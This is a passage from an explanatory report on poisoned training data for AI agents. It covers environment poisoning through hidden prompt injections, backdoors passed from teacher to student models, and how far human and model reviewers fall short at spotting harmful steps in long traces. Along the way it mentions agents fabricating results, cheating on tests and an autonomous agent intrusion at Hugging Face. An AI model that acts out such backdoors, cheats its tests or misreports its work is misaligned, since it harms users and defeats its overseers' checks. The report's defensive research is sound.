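Song and colleagues trained their coding agents on about 30,000 examples and their web agents on about 20,000. A hundred poisoned trajectories in Orca AgentInstruct would most likely have no effect on these agents, while the same hundred in SWE-Gym would make up 1% of the coding mixture. A reviewer who divided their time in proportion to file size would spend most of it on the source that matters least. It is better to find out the sampling multipliers first, or to review the examples drawn for training. Another team that downloads the full release may use different multipliers, so the first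 team's review may not apply to its training data.

### Checksums, signatures and dataset cards

A reviewer who has approved a dataset also has to make sure that the developer trains on the same file. The best-known demonstration that data can change after review concerns image datasets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied collections such as LAION-400M, which are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the curators looked at them. Some of the domain names had since expired, so anyone could buy them and put up different images. The researchers found that they could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60. They also described how an attacker could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, which would preserve the edit even if volunteers soon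 reverted it.

Trajectory datasets usually contain the recorded text itself, so later changes to a web page don't affect them. The hosted file can still change, because publishers upload new versions and an intruder with a publisher's password could do the same.

A checksum can reveal whether a file has changed since the checksum was made. It is a short string computed from the file's contents, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. Carlini and colleagues recommended that curators publish checksums along with their lists of web addresses. A checksum is less useful if it is posted next to the file, because an intruder could replace both.

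Pinning a dataset or program means requesting one exact past version, identified by a unique string, so that later changes have no effect. This works only if the downloading software checks that it received that version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, requested pinned versions of plugins but never checked that the code they ended up with matched.

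A digital signature shows whose secret key was used to sign a file, but not whether that person approved it. In June 2026, for example, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that these packages carried integrity signatures under SLSA, a framework for certifying how software was built.

A signed dataset can be poisoned even if no one stole the publisher's signing key. If a tool operator feeds bad content to the teacher model before an honest publisher signs the dataset, the signature covers the poisoned demonstrations too. Checksums, signatures and pinned versions can show that a file hasn't changed since publication, but not that it was clean when the publisher released it.

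A dataset card, the description a publisher posts with the data, can cover some of that earlier history. The card for *agentbake-traces*, zzh237's collection of about 4,900 files of agent traces, names the teacher model, Qwen3-32B, and says that a companion repository lists the exact version of each agent program used. It also discloses that the same model scored the traces, so the scores aren't an independent check. These details help a reviewer fill in the list of parties, but they are the publisher's own account. The card's sample download command doesn't specify a dataset version, so it fetches whichever one is current.

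*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents. It classes provenance checks and signing as preventive controls, meant to keep attacks out. Across safeguards of every kind, it identifies 660 cases in which a source links a safeguard to a particular attack. The sources had directly tested only 278 of these, and strong protection was uncommon.

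The most useful checksum may be one the reviewer computes at the end of the review. If the training software then rejects any file that doesn't match, nobody can swap the data between approval and training. For merged data, the reviewer should also record the versions of the original datasets and the conversion code, along with the multipliers and random seed used to draw examples, because changing any of these can change the training file.

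### Documented incidents

No real poisoning of a public trajectory dataset appears to have been documented. Boisvert et al. and Syros et al. made the poisoned trajectories for their experiments themselves.

Security teams take the threat of poisoned datasets seriously. On November 12, 2026, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by its Defender researchers and its AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them. The analysis discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to malicious activity by coding agents, including remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine.

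In July 2026, an attacker used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, which hosts many public trajectory datasets, including Toucan. No one has reported finding poisoned demonstrations in the malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent system, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

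On July 16, the same week it detected an intrusion, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It was still working out whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. A developer who recorded a dataset's checksum before July can check independently whether the file has changed.

A dataset that runs code when someone opens it is a different threat from one that teaches a model bad behavior. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction for models, between malware in a model's files and a backdoor the model has learned. A malware scan may catch the code, but it won't find a poisoned demonstration, which is only text. Reviewers also need to protect themselves from the code by opening unfamiliar datasets on an isolated machine and not running their loading scripts.

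The absence of known poisoning cases is fairly weak evidence that public trajectory datasets are clean. Hugging Face could reconstruct the July intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, but a poisoned demonstration leaves no such log. The developer would see the agent occasionally do something harmful, perhaps months after training, and might never trace it to a few lines in a downloaded file.

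## Trajectories collected by teacher models on uncontrolled websites

A developer who doesn't trust third-party datasets can collect trajectories instead. Paying people to demonstrate tasks on thousands of sites would cost too much, so developers usually record everything a strong teacher model does on websites or with tools. No vendor or publisher has had a chance to edit the recording, but strangers still write the pages and tool outputs that the teacher reads, and these become part of it.

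### How NNetNav collects trajectories

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs neither human demonstrations nor a list of tasks. In earlier pipelines, a model invented a task from a site's landing page and an agent then attempted it. Many of these tasks sounded plausible but were impossible, and they could involve only what the landing page showed. In NNetNav, the agent instead browses first, and a model then writes a goal that fits what the agent did.

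1. An explorer agent gets a website and a persona, which is a short description of an invented user, and browses as that user might.
2. After each action, a summarizer compares the page before and after and describes what changed.
3. Every four steps, up to a limit of 40, a labeler reads the descriptions so far and writes an instruction that could have led to them.
4. A scorer reads the instruction and the same descriptions and gives a score of 1 or 0. A 0 ends the run. After a 1, the pipeline stores the run so far as a demonstration, and the explorer carries on.
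5. For each stored step, a model reads the new instruction and the recorded page and writes a new action, because the explorer acted without that goal in mind.

The pipeline uses Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, for every role. Murty and colleagues ran it on 15 live websites, including Amazon, GitHub and BBC News, and on five self-hosted sites from the WebArena benchmark, such as a shop and a forum. They collected 10,272 demonstrations, or about 100,000 training steps. A much smaller student model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from completing 1.0% of WebArena's tasks to 16.3%.

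The pipeline rewrites actions, so the recorded action may not be the one that led to the next page. In most datasets, such a mismatch would be a reason to suspect tampering, but here untampered data can contain it too. Storing a run every four steps also duplicates problems in it. A 40-step run can yield ten demonstrations, each including all the pages of the one before, so an instruction planted near the start could appear in all ten under different goals.

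### Collection across the open web

Later pipelines cover far more than 20 sites. *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, in which a model reviewed the million highest-ranked sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The model either wrote a task for each site or rejected it as unsuitable. It rejected 85%, leaving 150,000 for agents to visit.

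In a test on 100 domains, the model that Trabucco and colleagues used for this filter caught all 50 unsafe ones but wrongly rejected about 15 safe ones. Because the model received only each site's address, it couldn't have detected hidden instructions on an otherwise ordinary page. After the agents attempted the tasks, a judge model estimated whether each attempt had succeeded. Trabucco and colleagues kept 7,463 demonstrations that the judge rated successful with full confidence and that passed some simpler checks. *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, which describes a later version of InSTA, reports 10,500.

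*BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 203,238 trajectories, each from a different website, with up to 300 browsers running at once. One model looked at a page and proposed a task, and another agent carried it out. About 30% of the 1.8 million recorded steps survived filtering, and the final training set is a sample of 200,000 of the remaining steps.

| | NNetNav | InSTA, first version | BrowserForge |
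|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 20 | 150,000 | about 203,000 |
| When a model writes the goal | After the run | Before, from the address | Before, from the page |
| What the judge sees | Descriptions of page changes | The task, all actions and the final page | The task and the last three screenshots |
| Data kept | 10,272 demonstrations | 7,463 demonstrations | 200,000 steps |

None of these judges compares every action with the full page that prompted it. InSTA's judge might receive a strange action from halfway through a run, but not the page the agent was reading at the time. BrowserForge's trajectories average 8.8 steps, so its judge typically receives nothing from the first half of a run. These omissions are reasonable if a developer only wants to know whether the agent finished the task.

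Tang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the teacher's reasoning in a uniform style. This helped the student, but it could remove evidence of poisoning, since the original reasoning may mention the planted instructions that misled the teacher. Their teacher received a list of page elements along with each screenshot, whereas the student gets only the screenshot. If hidden text in that list misled the teacher, the training example would contain an odd action with nothing visible to explain it. The hidden text couldn't act as a trigger for the student, though, because the student can't see it.

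### Environment poisoning

In environment poisoning, an attacker plants content in a website or tool so that a teacher model visiting it records a poisoned demonstration. Boisvert and colleagues, who introduced the term, write the poisoned observation as

o† = (o, t, j)

where o is the ordinary content, t is the trigger, and j is a prompt injection, meaning text written to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attacker chooses j so that the teacher is very likely to respond with the payload.

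The attacker never touches the dataset. The collection software accurately records what the page contained and what the teacher did, and the student learns to respond to such pages in the same way. Checksums and signatures would be valid, and a replay on the same page could confirm the recording. The payload may do no harm until the student works for a real user, because the explorer's persona during collection is invented and has no real secrets to reveal.

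Writing goals afterwards makes the diversion harder to see. If an agent has an assigned task and a page diverts it, a reviewer can compare the task with the actions and notice the difference. NNetNav's explorer has no assigned task. With δ1 to δt as the descriptions of page changes up to step t, the goal and its score come from the same material:

goal = labeler(δ1, ..., δt)

score = scorer(goal, δ1, ..., δt)

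The scorer can reject a run that makes no sense, but it has no independent record of what the agent was supposed to do.

Suppose an explorer is looking through a shop's order history when hidden text leads it to fill in a registration form on another site. The descriptions mention the form, so the labeler might write "Register for order updates", and the scorer would judge that the agent did so. A reviewer would then see an agent following its instructions. The new goal may also make the example less useful to the attacker, since the student would be trained on an agent doing something the user apparently asked for.

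A payload that doesn't change the page, such as a call that sends data to a server, is probably worse. The summarizer has little to describe, so the labeler writes a goal that fits the rest of the run, and the demonstration includes a data transfer that nobody requested. Rewriting the actions doesn't reliably remove the transfer, because the model that writes the new actions reads the same poisoned page. A careful reviewer could still catch it by checking what each action contributes to the goal.

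### The web and tool experiments

Boisvert and colleagues tested environment poisoning on websites and tools. For the web test, they followed the NNetNav method, again with Llama-3.1-70B as explorer, labeler and scorer, and added a hidden element to pages that the explorer visited. The element's text gave the agent a pretext for sending its goal to an outside address. The pipeline produced 54,000 steps, including 1,242 poisoned steps that had passed both the labeler and the scorer. The published figures don't include the poisoned runs that the filters removed, so it is unclear how much protection the filters gave.

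The tool test used the τ-Bench shop. The attacker controlled a tool that looked like a legitimate compliance logger, and its output contained an injected instruction to pass on the customer's personal details. This produced 200 poisoned trajectories among 4,000. In both tests, the researchers then fine-tuned a smaller student model on the collected data and gave it new tasks with the same injection present.

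| | Web | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Poison rate | 2.3% of steps | 5% of trajectories |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 41% | 17% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 91.65% | 100% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 16.3% | 43.8% |

Task success did not reveal the poison, just as it had not in the datasets that the researchers edited directly. Guardrail models flagged some of the poison but would have left enough in both datasets for an attack to work.

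### Whether this is only prompt injection

Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model might obey the injected text without any poisoned training, in which case the attack would not be new. They therefore tried the injection on students they had not fine-tuned, which gave the 41% and 17%. They attribute the increase after fine-tuning to the poisoned data.

Some of the rise from 41% could come from the web student becoming more competent rather than from the poison. It completed almost no tasks before fine-tuning, and an agent that can barely operate a browser may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. Testing a student fine-tuned on clean trajectories with the same injection would have separated the two effects, but the researchers report no such control. The tool result is more convincing because, before fine-tuning, that student could already complete nearly a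 quarter of its tasks but obeyed the injection only 17% of the time.

The test also reused the whole injected text as the trigger, so it doesn't show that the student would respond to t alone. An attacker would prefer to use t alone, because a harmless-looking phrase is much harder to filter out of a deployed agent's input than a passage of instructions addressed to AI agents. The experiment does show that poisoned trajectories can make a student much more likely to obey one particular injection, which the attacker could then post wherever the deployed agent is likely to go.

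Harmless-looking triggers worked when Boisvert and colleagues edited a dataset directly. They might also work on uncontrolled websites if the same phrase accompanied every injection, but the student model could just as easily learn to respond to the more conspicuous injected text.

### The odds of visiting a planted page

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then checked the matches through automatic grouping and manual review. It confirmed injections on 9,676 pages across 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or about one host in 87,000. If Tang and colleagues had drawn their 203,238 sites at random from those hosts, they would have included two or three with an injection somewhere.

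Even those might well have had no effect. Nearly half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a browsing agent doesn't normally read. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize web pages containing injections, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved more of the page's structure.

Google also scanned Common Crawl and found that most injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or efforts to keep AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data, but they were crude. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both scans searched for known kinds of wording in an archive that omits most social media, so they could easily have missed a carefully written injection.

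Chance encounters are therefore unlikely to supply the hundreds of poisoned steps that a web backdoor seems to need. An attacker who targets a particular collection effort is a more serious threat. Murty and colleagues name their 15 live sites, and anyone who can post on one of them could put text in front of a similar pipeline. The attacker doesn't have to own the site. Khodayari and colleagues found 220 injections in comments and other user posts, and 2,124 in third-party content such as job listings. The operator of a tool is in an even better position, because a pipeline that uses the tool will call it repeatedly.

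### Precautions during collection

A developer can restrict the teacher to an allowlist of approved sites. This keeps out domains that an attacker sets up to poison the data, but with a short list, more of the data comes from each site. NNetNav's live sites supplied about 370 demonstrations each, so one compromised page that many explorers visit could affect many of them.

BrowserForge, by contrast, collected one trajectory per site, and after filtering and sampling, each site contributed about one step on average. Boisvert and colleagues created a reliable web backdoor with 454 poisoned steps, so an attacker who needed that many would have to get several hundred sites into the collection. Tang and colleagues limited each site to one trajectory for variety, but capping the data from any one site is also a sensible security measure.

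Strangers can't plant content on self-hosted sites that nobody outside can write to, but training only on such sites produces a less capable student. In the NNetNav experiments, a student trained only on self-hosted sites completed 28.1% of tasks on live websites, compared with 35.2% for one trained on live sites. Tang and colleagues also found an advantage in variety. With the same amount of training data, their student got 41.3% of steps right after training on open-web trajectories and 32.7% after training on existing public ones. Developers who want the best agent will be tempted to collect trajectories on live sites despite the risk of poisoning.

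Saving the raw pages makes poisoning easier to detect, though it doesn't prevent it. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in parts of the HTML that browsers don't display, so a dataset of only screenshots would not show them. Murty and colleagues release both a screenshot and an accessibility tree for every step. A reviewer can look for text that is in the tree but not in the screenshot, although text below the visible part of the page will cause many false alarms. If someone discovers a new injection months later, the developer can also search all the saved pages for it.

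Withholding sensitive tools limits what a misled teacher can do. The original NNetNav agent had no action for calling outside services. Boisvert and colleagues added one, and their payload depended on it. The agent's instructions limited browsing to an approved list of addresses, but the new action accepted any address. Tang and colleagues gave their agent no such action and excluded tasks that require an account, a login or a payment.

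Under these limits, an agent that can type into forms or open any address can still send data out. The limits also mean that the student gets no practice with tools the teacher never had.

A teacher that resists injections would record fewer poisoned demonstrations. *RAISED* (2026) trains for this by inserting injections into the tool outputs of clean trajectories. The training target is what the original model would have done without the injection. The resulting trajectories contain malicious text that the agent ignores. A reviewer who finds an injection in a trajectory therefore has to check how the agent responded before deciding that the example is poisoned.

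### Simulated environments

Developers can also avoid outside websites and tools by having a language model write the tool outputs, as in ToolACE. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. Real environments give authentic observations, but tool calls can be expensive, and setting up and maintaining the environment takes a lot of engineering. Simulation is cheap, but the model may generate results that no real tool would return. A student trained on these results could learn to act as if nonexistent files or error messages were real, and a reviewer would have no real system to check the results against.

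Zeng and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from about 300,000 real software repositories on GitHub. A model simulates building each project, and whenever the simulated agent opens a file, the researchers replace the text the model invented with the file's real contents. This makes the observations more accurate but reintroduces text that strangers wrote. The researchers still consider the trajectories too noisy for fine-tuning, so they use them for further pretraining, which they expect to tolerate errors better.

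### Traits inherited from the teacher

A teacher model can pass on an unwanted trait even when the websites and tools it uses are trustworthy. Cloud and colleagues passed a fondness for owls from one model to another through number sequences, an effect they call subliminal learning. The trait generally didn't transfer unless the two models had the same base model or very closely matched ones. Their explanation is that when two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's output moves its parameters toward the other's, whatever the output is about. They tested numbers, code and written reasoning, but not agent trajectories.

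NNetNav's main student doesn't meet this condition, because Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B are different base models, though they belong to the same family. The condition does hold in another setup, where Murty and colleagues trained a small model on demonstrations it had produced itself. A reviewer should therefore find out whether the teacher and student came from the same base model, because if they did, reading the trajectories can't rule out an inherited trait.

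*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) describes a more direct route from teacher to student. The student writes its own responses during training and learns to match a backdoored teacher's probabilities for each next token. A small share of the prompts contain the trigger. The backdoor can pass to the student without any written example of the payload, so a reviewer of the training prompts would find no poisoned demonstration.

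## Reading long multi-step traces

Most of the attacks described so far leave evidence in the file, so a reviewer could in principle find a poisoned demonstration by reading it. But recent datasets are too large for anyone to read in full, and even a careful reader can mistake a harmful step for a routine one.

### Lengths and reading times

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, collected 107,185 trajectories of agents fixing reported problems in software projects. This dataset, Orchard-SWE, averages 47.5 turns and about 21,000 tokens per trajectory, even after the team removed trajectories longer than 64,000 tokens. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, trained a web-research agent on 68,231 trajectories with a mean length of 12,400 tokens and a maximum of about 45,000. *Safactory* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes SATraj-OS, a dataset of agents operating a desktop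 computer, with 10,496 trajectories and 158,196 steps, including screenshots.

For text, a rough estimate of the reading time is:

minutes = tokens × 0.75 words per token / 238 words per minute

The first figure is a common rule of thumb for English, and the second is a typical speed for adults reading non-fiction silently. The formula doesn't suit SATraj-OS because much of the evidence there is in images, so the table uses ten seconds per step for that dataset.

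| Dataset | Trajectories | Average length | Time per trajectory | Time for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-SWE | 107,185 | 21,000 tokens | 66 minutes | 118,000 hours |
| LiteResearcher | 68,231 | 12,400 tokens | 39 minutes | 44,000 hours |
| SATraj-OS | 10,496 | 15 steps | 2.5 minutes | 440 hours |

At 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need about 66 years to read Orchard-SWE once. This estimate is rough because code and raw data contain fewer words per token than prose, but people read them more slowly.

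The measured time to review a trace varies a lot. In *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark of mistakes in agent traces, annotators took an average of 30 minutes for a question-answering trace and 40 minutes for a coding trace. Four rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours per trace. At two hours each, reviewing the traces in Orchard-SWE would take about 214,000 hours. *MAADBench* (2026), which compares the effort of labeling traces across benchmarks, reports that three experts on another project spent only 84.3 person-hours on 184 traces, or about 27 minutes of combined work per trace.

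Skimming at ten seconds per turn cuts the reading time to about eight minutes for an Orchard-SWE trace and about 14,000 hours for the whole dataset. A reviewer could also read only what the agent wrote. If tool outputs made up three quarters of the text, as they do in Guo's dataset, this would cut the reading time for a trace from 66 minutes to about 16. But a trigger is likely to be in the skipped text, and ten seconds is rarely enough to check an action against the request or policy that might justify it.

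People who work with agents seem to skim long traces. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents with spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. It also cites a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on, which would make a payload near the end of a long run easier to miss.

Reviewers can skip some reading if they know which steps the student will learn from. Orchard-SWE includes 32,536 trajectories in which the agent failed its task. Peng and colleagues train only on the stretches of these where the teacher model judged in hindsight that the chance of success was rising. Someone reviewing the data for that training run can ignore the agent's actions outside those stretches, except as context for later ones. A team that downloads the dataset and trains on every action needs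 to review them all.

### Why the harmful step is hard to spot

The evidence that a step is wrong may be several steps away. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which an agent looks up the addresses of hotels in Miami. The lookup for one hotel times out, but the agent then tells the user it has found every address and supplies a specific one for that hotel. A reader who has forgotten the failed lookup would find this message convincing.

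*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the evidence further apart by design. In some of its trajectories, an early part establishes something the agent can use later, such as a permission or a tool's output. The danger comes only in the later part, where the agent either acts on what was established or checks first. A reader who has lost track of the early part can't tell whether the later action is safe.

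Traces are even harder to review when a single turn returns a whole source file, a long test log or the full structure of a web page. Qu and colleagues shorten them with a browsing tool that returns a summary of each page, tailored to the agent's question. This makes a trace quicker to read, but it leaves out the page itself, so if planted text distorted the summary, the reviewer sees only the distorted version. Qu and colleagues also replaced the original system prompts with a standard one, so the trace doesn't show exactly what instructions the teacher had.

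Looking through screenshots is the quickest way to read a dataset like SATraj-OS, but it misses any text that human visitors couldn't see. Visible threats aren't reliable signs of poisoning either, because SATraj-OS deliberately includes phishing pages, malicious scripts and deceptive pop-ups in its safety tasks.

Whether an action is proper also depends on what the user wanted and what the agent had permission to do. Wang and colleagues give annotators five questions to ask about a step, which would also work as a reviewer's checklist:

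- Did the user authorize it? An agent asked to compare hotels should not book one.
- Can the system support it? An agent with read-only access should not try to edit a document.
- Does the evidence support it? If a tool returns a price of $120, the agent should not report $90.
- Did the agent follow the required process? It should confirm the recipient and the amount before it transfers money.
- Does the agent know what has already happened? It should not report an email as sent after the email tool returned an error.

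A reader can detect the poisoned retail trajectory by asking the question about authorization, because the customer didn't request the data transfer and the shop's policy didn't call for it. But the reader has to think to ask it at that particular call, and an average Orchard-SWE trace has nearly 50 turns at which to ask all five questions.

A poisoned demonstration could also teach an agent to omit a step, such as an identity check, which leaves no harmful line to find. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, since the remaining text and tool use are ordinary. It also cites tests in which models tried to recognize runs that only appeared to succeed. No combination of the five models and five prompt styles scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

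### How well people and models judge traces

ATBench contains 1,000 synthetic trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. They average nine turns and 3,950 tokens, less than a fifth the length of an Orchard-SWE trace. A pipeline of language models wrote them around planned risks and labeled them. Each unsafe trajectory also has labels for where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm resulted.

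Five graduate students with a background in agent safety then audited the entire set. Two of them checked each trajectory, and a third settled disagreements. At the reading speed above, reading everything twice would take about 415 hours. The students changed the safe or unsafe verdict on only five trajectories, four of them from unsafe to safe. They also corrected 165 of the more detailed labels, in 129 trajectories.

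Five changes in 1,000 is weak evidence that people judge traces reliably, because the reviewers started from existing labels. The audit measured how often they disagreed with a verdict, and checking a verdict is easier than finding an unsafe trajectory without one. In a separate test, three people independently labeled 50 trajectories that they knew in advance were unsafe. They matched the final label for the source of the risk 84.7% of the time and the label for the agent's error 67.3% of the time.

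Li and colleagues gave the same trajectories to general-purpose language models and purpose-built detectors. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score, 76.7%. F1 combines the share of unsafe trajectories that a model catches (87.1% for GPT-5.4) with the share of its alarms that are correct (68.5%). These figures imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 40% of the safe trajectories. At that rate, it would raise about 42,000 false alarms on a clean copy of Orchard-SWE. The real number would probably be lower, because some of ATBench's safe trajectories contain a danger that the agent resisted, and these are easy to mistake for unsafe ones.

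GPT-5.4 did much worse at explaining what had gone wrong. It identified the source of the risk in 33.6% of unsafe trajectories and the agent's error in 13.5%. It was almost never right when the source was a malicious tool. This weakness matters because a reviewer who finds one poisoned trajectory needs to know where its cue came from to search for the others.

HINTBench has 596 trajectories, averaging 24 steps each. Their risks come from the agent's own mistakes, not from an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked people and models to judge whole traces, then to find the risky steps and name the type of mistake. A predicted step counts as correct if it is within three steps of the true one, so the accepted range can cover seven of the 24 steps in an average trace. The scores below are F1, from 0 to 100, for the 536 synthetic trajectories.

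| | Judging the whole trace | Finding the risky step | Finding it and naming one of five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 59.4 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 44.4 |

People find the problematic step almost as well as they judge the whole trace, but the models are much worse at finding it. A reviewer who gets only a verdict from a model therefore still has to search the trace for the reason. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 was slightly better at finding steps on its high reasoning setting than on medium, but worse at judging traces.

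The human scores somewhat overstate how well people would do in practice. The three people who took the test had trained alongside the annotation team. Wang and colleagues also kept only trajectories that three annotators had unanimously accepted, which left out the 331 of 1,147 candidates that the annotators disagreed about. Real data will include more of these ambiguous cases.

In another test, Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe trace off right after its first risky action. The best score for judging traces was only 64.4, and most general-purpose models tended to call traces safe. Models may rely partly on seeing the consequences of an action, although this test also used a different mix of safe and unsafe traces. In the poisoned retail trajectory, nothing visibly goes wrong after the data transfer.

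Models can do well when they are told what to look for. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) used models to find runs in which a coding agent had cheated on its tests. When the instructions described this kind of cheating, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating runs and flagged 5% of the honest ones. Adding six examples of cheating to the instructions reduced the share it caught to 58%, perhaps because it focused on similar cases. Zhong and colleagues also showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent copying the official solution from a project's version history. The model labeled this a routine step until they gave it a report describing the exploit.

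A reviewer using one of the stronger models released since these tests would probably get better results. But ATBench and HINTBench both test visible risk, not deliberately hidden poison. HINTBench excludes attacks. ATBench includes prompt injections and malicious tools, but its trajectories were written to show a failure that a labeler could recognize, whereas an attacker would try to make the payload look like normal work. Unsafe trajectories also make up about half of ATBench and nearly three quarters of HINTBench. The smallest tool-use attack that worked reliably for Boisvert and colleagues had 40 clean trajectories for every poisoned one, and a reader is presumably less alert after 40 harmless traces.

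### Summaries and action lists

Summaries are the most obvious way to save time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can use them to check the work of a web-browsing agent, in three studies with twelve participants each. In the first study, participants had short summaries along with the agent's full list of steps. One task was to work out the savings from annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made up an estimate, and only three of the six participants noticed.

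The second study compared kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its actions and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between kinds of summary, so the comparison is rough. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said the process had seemed reasonable, and a poisoned trajectory can easily seem reasonable too.

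In the third study, a new interface based on the list of requirements helped people find errors faster, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The participants were looking for ordinary mistakes, not sabotage, but a dataset reviewer could just as easily assume that a faster review was a thorough one.

A model can point reviewers to the parts of a trace worth reading instead of summarizing it. The failed web searches in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens, or nearly three and a half hours of reading each. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a few suspicious passages per trace, and an annotator checked them and could correct or discard them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a more cautious method for coding traces, in which the same model drafted the labels but two people still reviewed the complete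 trajectory. Pointers save time only if reviewers skip the rest of the trace, and then they will miss whatever the model missed. Planted text that misled the teacher might also mislead the model helping the reviewer.

An action-only view lists the tool calls and their inputs without the observations. This makes odd calls easier to notice, but it hides the trigger and much of the evidence about whether a call was proper.

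The list of actions may also be incomplete. An agent can run a helper script with one short command, and the script can open files or contact a server without any of this appearing in the trajectory. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that catches such activity by monitoring the agent's computer from outside the agent's software. The tool has to be running while the agent works, so it can't fill the gaps in an existing dataset.

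### Comparing runs

A step that looks normal in one trace may stand out next to other attempts at the same task. Orchard-SWE is well suited to this comparison because it has about 5.6 trajectories for each of its 19,287 tasks. For *CodeTracer* (2026), each annotator had the reference solution and read all the runs of a task together, across 15 combinations of model and agent software. When two annotators independently marked the step where a run went wrong, their agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

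Software can do part of the comparison. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a program that lines up two coding runs and marks actions that are missing from one or in a different order. An unrequested data transfer should show up as an action with no counterpart. The program will also mark many harmless differences, because agents solve the same problem in different ways. If every run of a task used the same compromised tool, the payload could appear in all of them, and the comparison would show nothing unusual.

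Hodoscope compares whole groups of runs, such as those from different models. A language model first reduces each action to about ten words on what the agent did and ten on why. The software then places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together, and calculates for each point:

difference = density of one group's actions − average density in the other groups

High values mark behavior that is unusually common in one group, and the reviewer reads a few examples from those areas. Zhong and colleagues tested this on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of coding runs. A reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach a confirmed case of cheating within about four actions in each set, compared with an average of 6, 29 and 91 actions under random selection. The tool also revealed a flaw in the Commit0 benchmark that let agents copy the original code from the project's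 history. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

A reviewer looking for poisoned data could group trajectories by source or by tool server, so that one bad supplier stands out. But the method needs a behavior to be fairly common in one group. Zhong and colleagues warn that a rare behavior may not form a visible cluster. The cheating they looked for made up 1.1% of actions in one set and 2.0% in another. A hundred poisoned trajectories in Orchard-SWE, with one harmful step each, would be about 0.002% of the steps. An attacker who spread the poisoned trajectories evenly across the groups would also remove the difference that the method measures.

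The summaries also omit details, because Zhong and colleagues tell the model to leave out specific names and file paths so that similar actions in different projects are grouped together. A transfer to an attacker's server could get much the same summary as a transfer to the company's own. The original call is still available, but the reviewer has to open it.

### Outbound addresses and rare tools

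A short script can list every web address an agent sent data to and every tool it called, with a count for each. The list preserves specific names, so someone who knows the business can read it in an afternoon and ask who owns each unfamiliar address. If a hundred payloads use the same server, it appears as one line with a count of 100.

This works best for customer service data, where an agent should contact only a few known systems. It is much less useful for web browsing. Tang and colleagues collected trajectories from more than 203,000 websites, so nearly every address in their data is rare. The list of tools has the opposite problem, because a payload may use a common tool. The retail attack used a tool the agent already had, and a hundred calls among 4,000 trajectories would not look rare.

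The lists also depend on what the trace records. The retail call as printed shows no destination, so it would add nothing to the list of addresses. A transfer made by a helper script would also be missing from that list, unless the destination appeared in the command that started the script.

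## Checking correctness when the environment cannot be replayed

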